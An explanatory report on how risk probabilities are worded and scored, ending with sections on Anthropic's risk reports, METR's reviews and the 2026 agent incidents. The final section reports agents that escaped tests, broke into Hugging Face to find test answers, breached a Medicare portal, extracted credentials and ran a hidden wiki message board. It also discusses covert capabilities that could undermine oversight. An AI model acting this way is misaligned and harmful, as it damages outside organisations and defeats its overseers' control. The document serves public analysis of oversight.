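| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

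The same phrase can mean different things on the two scales. A 15% risk is "very unlikely" to an American analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. On the American scale, the "remote" risk that British officials saw in beef would have been 1–5%, which is too high to be reassuring about a food that most of the country ate.

Neither scale is much use for rare disasters. The American one stops at 1%, and the IPCC puts everything from 0 to 1% in a single category. NASA managers' 1 in 100,000 and the engineers' 1 in 100 would both count as "exceptionally unlikely". The AI developer Anthropic rates catastrophic risks as "very low" or "low", which raises the same difficulty.

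Both organisations also rate confidence, which is a judgement about the evidence, not the event. For example, anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The IPCC's five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", depend on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to treat these levels as probabilities. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But according to NIU, the intelligence agencies' university, the directive did not define confidence levels, so agencies have used them inconsistently.

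A US intelligence report of January 2017 shows the confusion that can result. The CIA, FBI and National Security Agency (NSA) judged that Russia had interfered in the 2016 US presidential election to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" in this judgement and the NSA had "moderate confidence". Friedman and colleagues point out that the report included a table of likelihood phrases but used none of them in its main judgements. Readers could not tell whether "moderate confidence" meant a 60% chance of being right or a 90% chance based on thinner evidence.

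### How readers interpret the words

A scale works only if readers know it. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested this on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. They read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability the report's writers had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase. The table below compares the median estimates of readers with and without a range in the text.

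| Phrase | IPCC meaning | No range in the text | Range beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the ranges, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three, the same as "unlikely". A quarter of the participants put "very likely" below 70%. Words alone therefore weaken warnings, and they can also make a sincere reassurance sound more worrying than the speaker intended. Printing the range reduced the share of answers outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%, so much of the misunderstanding remained.

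Budescu and colleagues later repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people interpreted the probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, as Budescu (2016) reported in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. On average, the public interpreted "very unlikely" as 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

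Readers interpret the American scale more accurately. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people, mostly Australians, sentences from US intelligence reports. When people saw only the words, 59% of their best guesses of the probability fell within the official range. This rose to 82% when the range appeared in brackets beside the words, but only to 64% when people were offered a link to a table of definitions, which fewer than half ever clicked. An organisation that defines "low risk" in an appendix should expect most readers to rely on their own definition.

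The IPCC's ranges overlap and the American ones don't, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. Budescu wants the IPCC to redraw its categories to match ordinary usage, where "very unlikely" covers much more than 0–10%. That would help with most climate findings, but Wintle and colleagues note that some words may need to be reserved for the most extreme probabilities. It would be better to describe a one-in-a-thousand risk with the number itself.

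Wording can also affect what people think of the experts. A news report, *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025), describes a University of Essex study of more than 4,000 UK residents. Some of the IPCC's phrases made participants think that scientists were "divided", even though the phrases describe how likely an outcome is, not how far scientists agree. Officials who choose a vague word to avoid a dispute over numbers may therefore make experts seem to disagree.

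### The Brier score

Once forecasters state numbers, others can score them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), averaged over N forecasts:

B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In an invented example, two officials forecast the same five dangers. One gives each danger its own probability, and the other says 5% for all five.

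| Danger | Happened? | First official | Squared error | Second official | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | No | 10% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Bank run | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Epidemic | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 5% | 0.9025 |
| Dam failure | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Blackout | No | 10% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | 0.062 | | 0.1825 |

The second official had the smaller error on four of the five dangers but by far the worse score overall. However, five forecasts are too few to judge anyone by. If the epidemic had not happened, the second official would have had the better score, 0.0025 compared with 0.102 for the first.

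The score's great merit is that forecasters do best, on average, by saying what they believe. Suppose an official believes that the probability is q but announces f. The score the official should expect is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f².

Multiplying this out gives q − 2qf + f², which is the same as

(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The official's choice of f affects only the first part, which falls to its minimum of zero when f = q. An official who believes there is a 30% chance and says so expects a score of 0.21. Saying 10% instead raises the expected score to 0.25.

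This works because the error is squared. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, the same official, who believes the chance is 30%, would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 0%. That rule would reward officials for giving a 0% chance to every danger they thought less likely than not.

Squaring also keeps the penalty for small distortions low. Saying 5% when you believe 15% adds only 0.01 to the penalty per forecast on average, and a minister facing an election might accept that. The proof assumes that forecasters care only about their score.

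The Brier score is nearly useless for comparing forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one official puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and another puts it at 0.001%. If nothing happens, they score 0.000001 and 0.0000000001. If the disaster strikes, they score 0.998 and 0.99998. The scores are almost the same in both cases, even though the first official thought the disaster a hundred times more likely.

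The logarithmic score, another rule that rewards honesty, does separate them after a disaster. Its penalty when the event happens is −ln f, which is 6.9 for the first forecast and 11.5 for the second. The penalty for a forecast of 0% is infinite, so Friedman and colleagues had to alter the 19% of forecasts in their study that were either 0% or 100% before they could use the score. But while nothing happens, no rule can distinguish the two forecasts without thousands of trials, as the Shuttle's clean record showed.

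### How well calibrated analysts are

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy. A Canadian government unit is an exception. From 2005 to 2011, its analysts covering the Middle East and Africa attached numbers to forecasts in internal drafts, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely", but the numbers didn't appear in the finished reports.

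Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. Statisticians can split that score into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016.

The first number is the score analysts would have received if they had always forecast the overall frequency of events. They improved on it by 0.182 because they could tell likely events from unlikely ones, and lost 0.016 because their probabilities didn't quite match how often the events happened. The mismatch was typically about 13 percentage points, mostly because the forecasts were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75% to 90%, could remove most of it.

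The result is impressive, but Alan Barnes had himself promoted the use of numbers in the unit. Outside experts judged the outcomes, but the researchers had to drop about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the events were too vague for anyone to say clearly whether they had happened, which made even precise probabilities of little use. When the researchers included these forecasts with partial marks, the score worsened only to 0.090. A follow-up by Mandel and Barnes (2017), *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

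Unlike the officials who reassured the public about beef or the Shuttle, these analysts were too cautious, especially on the subjects that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest this is because analysts must defend their judgements to sceptical managers and readers. The analysts also had no public to calm. So the Canadian record shows that officials can make well-calibrated forecasts in private, but not that they would publish them. We can also learn almost nothing from it about rare disasters, because the unit's scale had no step between 0 and 10%.

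### What rounding loses

Friedman and colleagues measured how much information is lost when forecasters use words instead of numbers. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions about world politics, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. They then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the range of probabilities that the matching word covers, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. The top 2% of performers each year are called "superforecasters".

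| Forecasts rounded to | Median loss, all forecasters | Median loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ICD 203 phrases | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Three levels, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two levels, as with "we judge that" | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' percentages look large partly because their scores started close to zero. Most forecasters would lose very little accuracy by using the seven official phrases if readers took each phrase to mean the middle of its range. The experiments show that readers often don't, so the loss in practice is probably greater.

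### False precision

Opponents of numerical probabilities say that the numbers suggest more knowledge than anyone has. A leading intelligence textbook questions whether a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance in anything but strength of conviction. In the tournament, rounding away the finer distinctions made forecasts worse, even among untrained people working alone, so those distinctions were not just noise.

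A recent opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes a similar complaint about ICD 203. The writer, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says that the scale requires overly fine distinctions and that analysts rarely use it. But the official ranges are up to 25 percentage points wide. The writer also calls analysts "quite unlikely" to use the scale and explains in brackets that this means less than 30% of the time. Supporters of the scale want analysts to pair probability words with numbers in the same way.

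A numerical range such as "between 55 and 80%" is as cautious as "likely", and it also shows the reader how uncertain the estimate is. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a range to a word where the evidence allows one. They also recommend that each expert write down an estimate before the group discusses it, which would have exposed the disagreement on Kent's board before the estimate went out. Barnes's analysts at first resisted numbers because readers might think someone had calculated them scientifically. Wintle and colleagues report that the analysts got used to using numbers and that the numbers drew more attention to the judgements themselves.

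The objection is stronger for extreme probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all forecasts below about 14% to a single value, the typical score improved slightly, though the average score worsened. Ordinary forecasters' distinctions between probabilities like 2% and 8% apparently contained little information, while superforecasters' distinctions were valuable even in this range. The questions closed after 76 days on average, so the results may not apply to dangers that take years to develop.

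Numbers can also mislead when nobody understands the process well enough to estimate a probability. In that case, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to describe the evidence and the level of agreement without giving a probability. If authors know only the order of magnitude, they should give that. NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 did not meet this standard, because no analysis supported it. The philosopher Corey Dethier argues in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (2023) that the IPCC's own likelihoods come from two different kinds of statistics, so they measure how well the evidence fits a claim and are not straightforward probabilities.

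Doubt about the analysis can itself change the number. Suppose engineers calculate that a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year, but think there is a 10% chance that their model is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 100. Their overall estimate should be

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1 in 900. That is eleven times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the engineers publish "1 in 10,000" and mention their "medium confidence" separately, few readers will guess that the risk is so much higher.

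## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, publishes risk reports that set out its arguments about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. It rated one kind of catastrophic risk "very low" in October 2025 and February 2026, and "low" in August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed all or part of each report. Outsiders can therefore follow one safety claim over time, as new evidence arrived and a second organisation checked it.

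### From "very low" to "low"

In the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged sabotage risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible". They defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model would act on its own, against its developers' intentions, and contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They looked mainly at Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they began writing, and were "moderately confident" that it had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected.

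Anthropic wrote the pilot as practice for duties it might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules that it writes for itself. Bowman and colleagues only described the risk as they saw it, and avoided the usual term "safety case" because it might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance. This was candid, but it also meant that the pilot set no level of risk at which the models would fail.

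"Very low" is imprecise. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says Anthropic uses it to mean that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions, which explains one adjective with another. The pilot's stated conclusion gives no probability or time period, and it doesn't specify any observation that would show it to be wrong. Readers have to supply their own number, and the experiments with climate reports showed that this number can be far from the one the writer had in mind.

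Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 kept the rating for sabotage at "very low". The August report, which covers the company's models as of 15 July, raised the rating to "low" and calls the danger "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended. The models included the unreleased "Model 2", which Anthropic's staff already used heavily. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) both report that Anthropic attributed the change to a series of recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests. Anthropic added that the evidence could plausibly still support "very low".

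Unlike British ministers, who had grown more confident about beef as the evidence got worse, Anthropic grew less confident. This hurt the company somewhat, because most press coverage led with the higher rating, and within about two months the company had filed with American regulators to sell shares to the public.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large the change was. The risk might have gone from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. Anthropic also doesn't state the period the risk covers, which matters as much as the number. It publishes these reports every three to six months. If "low" meant a 1% chance of catastrophe in each half-year, the chance over five years would be nearly 10%. If it meant 1% over the whole five years, the risk would be about a tenth as large.

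### A threshold with a number

One claim in the August report comes closer to being falsifiable. It concerns the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that people can't keep it safe. Anthropic expects this to become a concern when AI brings about "a doubling of the pace of progress" from the rate before AI began to help. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic said it had not reached this threshold, but was less confident of that than before.

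Anthropic's claim about a doubling is numerical, so evidence could show that it was wrong. But the pace of AI progress has no agreed unit. A company might measure how fast its models' test scores rise, or how fast the computing power needed for a given score falls, and find that one rate has doubled but the other has not.

Anthropic can also change the threshold, as it did in its Responsible Scaling Policy between the February and August reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes the update. The revision may have been an improvement, but a reader comparing the two reports has to account for changes in both the models and the threshold.

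There is also disagreement about what Anthropic should have to do after crossing the line. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that its current policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). NASA's booster manager used the same kind of flexibility to waive his own launch constraint.

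### The argument of August 2026

Anthropic's case about misalignment takes up much of a 186-page document. The company splits the risk by cause, and for each cause asks how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do if unchecked, and whether safeguards would prevent that harm. In outline,

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if unchecked × chance that safeguards fail.

Each part gets a rating in words.

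| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known from the models' past behaviour | Expected harm low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in certain situations | Expected harm low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present throughout the model's behaviour | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic also claims that it has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

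Splitting the risk this way lets critics say which part they reject. It also shows that the argument is most vulnerable in the last row. This row covers the worst kind of misalignment, where Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards, so the argument depends heavily on that kind being "very unlikely".

Four arguments support that rating. Earlier Claude models did not turn out to be severely misaligned. Anthropic has deliberately trained models to misbehave, and what it learned makes an unnoticed case seem less likely. The current models' training probably didn't produce severe misalignment. Finally, Anthropic's staff looked for signs of misalignment and did not find the severe kind. Anthropic says that the first and last arguments each make severe hidden misalignment "unlikely" and that the middle two each make it "somewhat unlikely", so none of the four is enough alone for a rating of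 "very unlikely".

Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. To take invented numbers, if four independent arguments each cut the odds to a third of their previous value, even odds become 1 to 81. But arguments that share a false assumption can fail together. Much of Anthropic's case relies on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company relies on. If that claim is right, serious misbehaviour would probably have been noticed, so the fact that nobody has seen any is good evidence that there isn't any.

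### What silence is worth

The strength of that inference can be worked out. Let m be the probability, before anyone checks, that a model has a serious hidden problem, and let d be the probability that the checks would reveal the problem if it existed. If the checks find nothing, the probability that the problem exists anyway is

m(1 − d) / [m(1 − d) + (1 − m)].

Suppose that m is 10%, an invented figure.

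| Chance that checks would reveal the problem | Chance that it exists after clean checks |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 0% | 10% |

The same clean result can mean that the danger is a hundredth of what people feared, or that they have learned nothing.

Nobody knows d exactly, and that uncertainty matters a lot. Suppose that Anthropic's researchers are 80% sure that their checks would catch the problem 99% of the time, but think there is a 20% chance that the checks can't detect it at all. After clean checks, the probability of a hidden problem is 2.3%, about twenty times the figure in the first row of the table. Repeating the same checks can never bring it below 2.2%, because the remaining doubt is about whether the checks work. NASA's managers didn't have this doubt, because they were certain to notice the loss of a Shuttle, though they had only 24 clean flights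 to go on.

The 2026 incidents provide some evidence about d. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in them. This is mildly reassuring, but a list of discovered incidents would omit most successful concealments.

Deliberate tests are more informative. Anthropic can plant a problem and see whether its staff and monitoring systems find it, much as the Shuttle's booster manufacturer cut O-rings to learn how much material they could lose and still seal. Such a test supports the premise only if the planted problem resembles the one people fear. Anthropic acknowledges limits of this kind, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that they may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. But the rating has no number attached, so a reader can't tell how much any of these doubts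 affected it.

An ordinary lapse by people can also go unseen for a long time. Anthropic uses software filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were not running on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic published its February risk report during those eleven months. Although no model hid anything in this case, the gap is a reason to be careful with any argument that a company would have noticed a problem.

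Outsiders know about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in August. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who at first doubted the value of these documents, credits the company for being open about it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he calls the August report moderately good news overall, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An outside reviewer who sees what the company left out can test that presumption.

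The August report also contains Claude's review of the assessment. Praise from Claude would be weak evidence of safety, since a misaligned model would also have every reason to endorse a finding that it was safe. Criticism from Claude could be useful, because people can check an alleged flaw in an argument regardless of who points it out.

### METR's reviews up to September 2026

METR's first review accompanied the pilot in October 2025. Anthropic had redacted some passages because they might help people misuse its models or were commercially sensitive. It showed METR all of the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). METR agreed with the company's assessment of the risk but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic's own stress-testing team reached much the same view in a separate review. METR also warned that its methods would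 not work against a developer that tried to game the review, so its agreement partly depended on Anthropic's good faith.

In March 2026, METR published reviews of two versions of a separate report on sabotage risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again saw an unredacted text, along with other material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have improved the report in places.

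METR's May 2026 review was harsher. In its February report, Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development, in any field, was "very low". METR read that section along with material Anthropic had not published, and found problems with a survey of the company's staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

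The conclusion may still have been true even though METR rejected the argument for it, and the same could be said of many of the official statements about beef. But a rating is useful to outsiders mainly as a summary of evidence, so they learned little from "very low" if the evidence did not establish it.

On 1 September 2026, METR published a short assessment of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and its ability to do AI research. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. Few readers would call an assessment fully independent if the company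 being assessed could edit it, but METR's disclosure let them judge for themselves.

### Evaluators inside the company

That September, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and he compared the idea to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Anthropic and other companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

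The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious users or competitors. It instead shows that information to evaluators, who report their conclusions to the public.

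METR's next review appeared five days later, under older and stricter terms. It covered the misalignment section of the August report, which rated the risk "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove any part, but it removed nothing. After hearing from the company, the reviewers adjusted some wording and improved a method but changed none of their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they questioned Anthropic's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

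A company's power to veto a review affects readers' trust even when the company never uses it. Readers see only the reviews the company has allowed, and they can't know whether it would have allowed a worse one. Without a veto, a favourable review is stronger evidence, because an unfavourable one would have been published too.

### The November reviews

On 5 November, METR published two documents based on much wider access, including extensive internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

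These two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the danger is still small. But the second casts doubt on the most checkable claim in the August report, that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. METR also used vague words, such as "plausible", which could mean a 20% chance or a 60% chance.

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR writes that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

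That is a serious reason, because if Anthropic has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular one served. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly how much is missing.

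The loss is greater because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reported that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement about AI research. American bank supervisors faced a similar problem in 2009 and published estimated losses for each bank so that investors could judge the figures themselves.

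### Can METR act as a check?

S. E. Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that this reliance is misplaced because METR has too little independence, too few staff and no authority.

Doubts about METR's independence start with its own disclosures. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which would otherwise be expensive.

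Gyges also traces METR's funding. Holden Karnofsky, one of the pilot report's four main writers, is married to Anthropic's president and used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy once funded the organisation METR split off from. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

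METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Amodei's comparison with banking is weakest on authority, because bank supervisors work for the government and banks can't dismiss them. In 2009, supervisors could require ten banks to raise capital within six months. METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic can end the arrangement.

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This rules out the most direct conflicts of interest but does not address friendships or shared funders. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Several evaluators with different ties would be harder to influence than one. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators'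 expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, proposed a different safeguard shortly after Gyges's article appeared. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could judge its reasoning, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra also thinks it is too early to speak of verifying AI companies' safety claims, which are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or disprove, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing better evidence.

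This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it works only if the evidence is published. Six weeks later, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so the safeguard was largely missing for that assessment.

METR's record offers some evidence about its independence. Its agreement that the risk is low is weak evidence, because a lenient reviewer would have agreed whether or not the rating was right, and a strict one would also have agreed if it was. The criticism in May and the disagreement over the threshold in November are stronger evidence, since a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic would probably have avoided both. But METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to use, which is when friendships and the threat of losing access would matter most. Nobody has a good answer to Gyges's point about authority. Better disclosure can make METR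 more believable, but only a law or a binding contract could oblige Anthropic to act on METR's findings.

### Today's models and the long run

People who hear that Anthropic rates its risks as "low" may be puzzled that some AI developers talk about human extinction. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, points out that leaders of AI companies regularly acknowledge a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. Those are personal estimates about systems that don't exist yet, while the August rating was about particular models on a particular date.

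A low risk rating can be consistent with a large long-run estimate of risk. In an invented example, an employee puts the chance of extinction this year at 1 in 10,000 and expects the yearly risk to double every year as the models improve. The chance over ten years is then about 10%, with roughly half of it in the final year. This employee could honestly call the current models low-risk and still be frightened about the next decade. A large long-run estimate therefore doesn't prove that the rating was dishonest, but the rating also doesn't settle whether building more powerful AI is safe.

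Anthropic's leaders can blur the difference too. So8res, a critic, recounts that the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By So8res's account, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A listener could not have known whether he meant current or future models, or what number he had in mind.

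The two kinds of risk are also linked, because Anthropic uses its current models to write software and produce training data for the next ones. The pilot's definition of sabotage covered this by including actions that contribute to a catastrophe later. A rating of "low" for the models of July 2026 is therefore partly a judgement about their successors, and any mistake in it could be hard to see until those successors are in use.

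## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the law on misleading safety statements

Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" after learning that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had more serious incidents in the same months. Both companies' incidents involved agents, AI models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own. Nobody is known to have been physically harmed, but the incidents became the first real test of new laws on what AI developers may say about danger and what they must report.

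### The main incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't know either. It contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

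Another OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. A minister later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) used them to work out who knew what and when. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents may also have compromised three other Australian government systems.

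OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German programming wiki and used it as a message board. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 of their posts, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for similar cases and found six in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Three organisations were affected. In the worst case, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test machines connected to the internet.

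| Incident | Earlier public statement about containment | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | None known | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (one not yet reached) | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI: German wiki | None known from before it began | Around May, for about two months | Weeks before the public | Not known | 4 September, from outside researchers |
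| OpenAI: Medicare portal | "Environments are continuously monitored" | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, from Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | The same statement | From 10 July | 19–20 July, after earlier warning signs | 20–21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |

The table includes only incidents that somebody looked for and then disclosed. 0dev's *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems* reports a further case from January that Anthropic's review missed at first. 0dev is an anonymous website and a weak source, but if it is right, a search of more than 141,000 runs found only three of at least four incidents. In July, several other leading developers had disclosed no such incidents, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out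 that this doesn't mean none had occurred. Meta has since reported incidents too.

### What the companies had said beforehand

The sentence about continuous monitoring comes closest to a promise. It is from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to comply with California's law, and it appears in a passage about protecting OpenAI's own assets, such as its model files. OpenAI did not promise that agents could never get out of a test.

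The sentence may have been true, but a reader who learns that a company monitors its systems still doesn't know what its staff will do when an alarm goes off. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission.

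OpenAI also limited the framework to models it has released to outsiders and, "in some cases", those it uses internally. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

By May OpenAI had offered a more specific reassurance. According to AI News, the company's monitoring of internal agents had produced no alerts at the highest severity level. As with Anthropic's clean checks, the value of that result depends on how likely the monitoring was to catch a serious problem. OpenAI later traced the first message on its agents' improvised message board to 12 May.

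In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models could pose serious cybersecurity risks, according to the OECD's machine-written summary, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025). The public therefore had some warning that the models might become capable of dangerous hacking, but no estimate of how likely they were to escape from a test.

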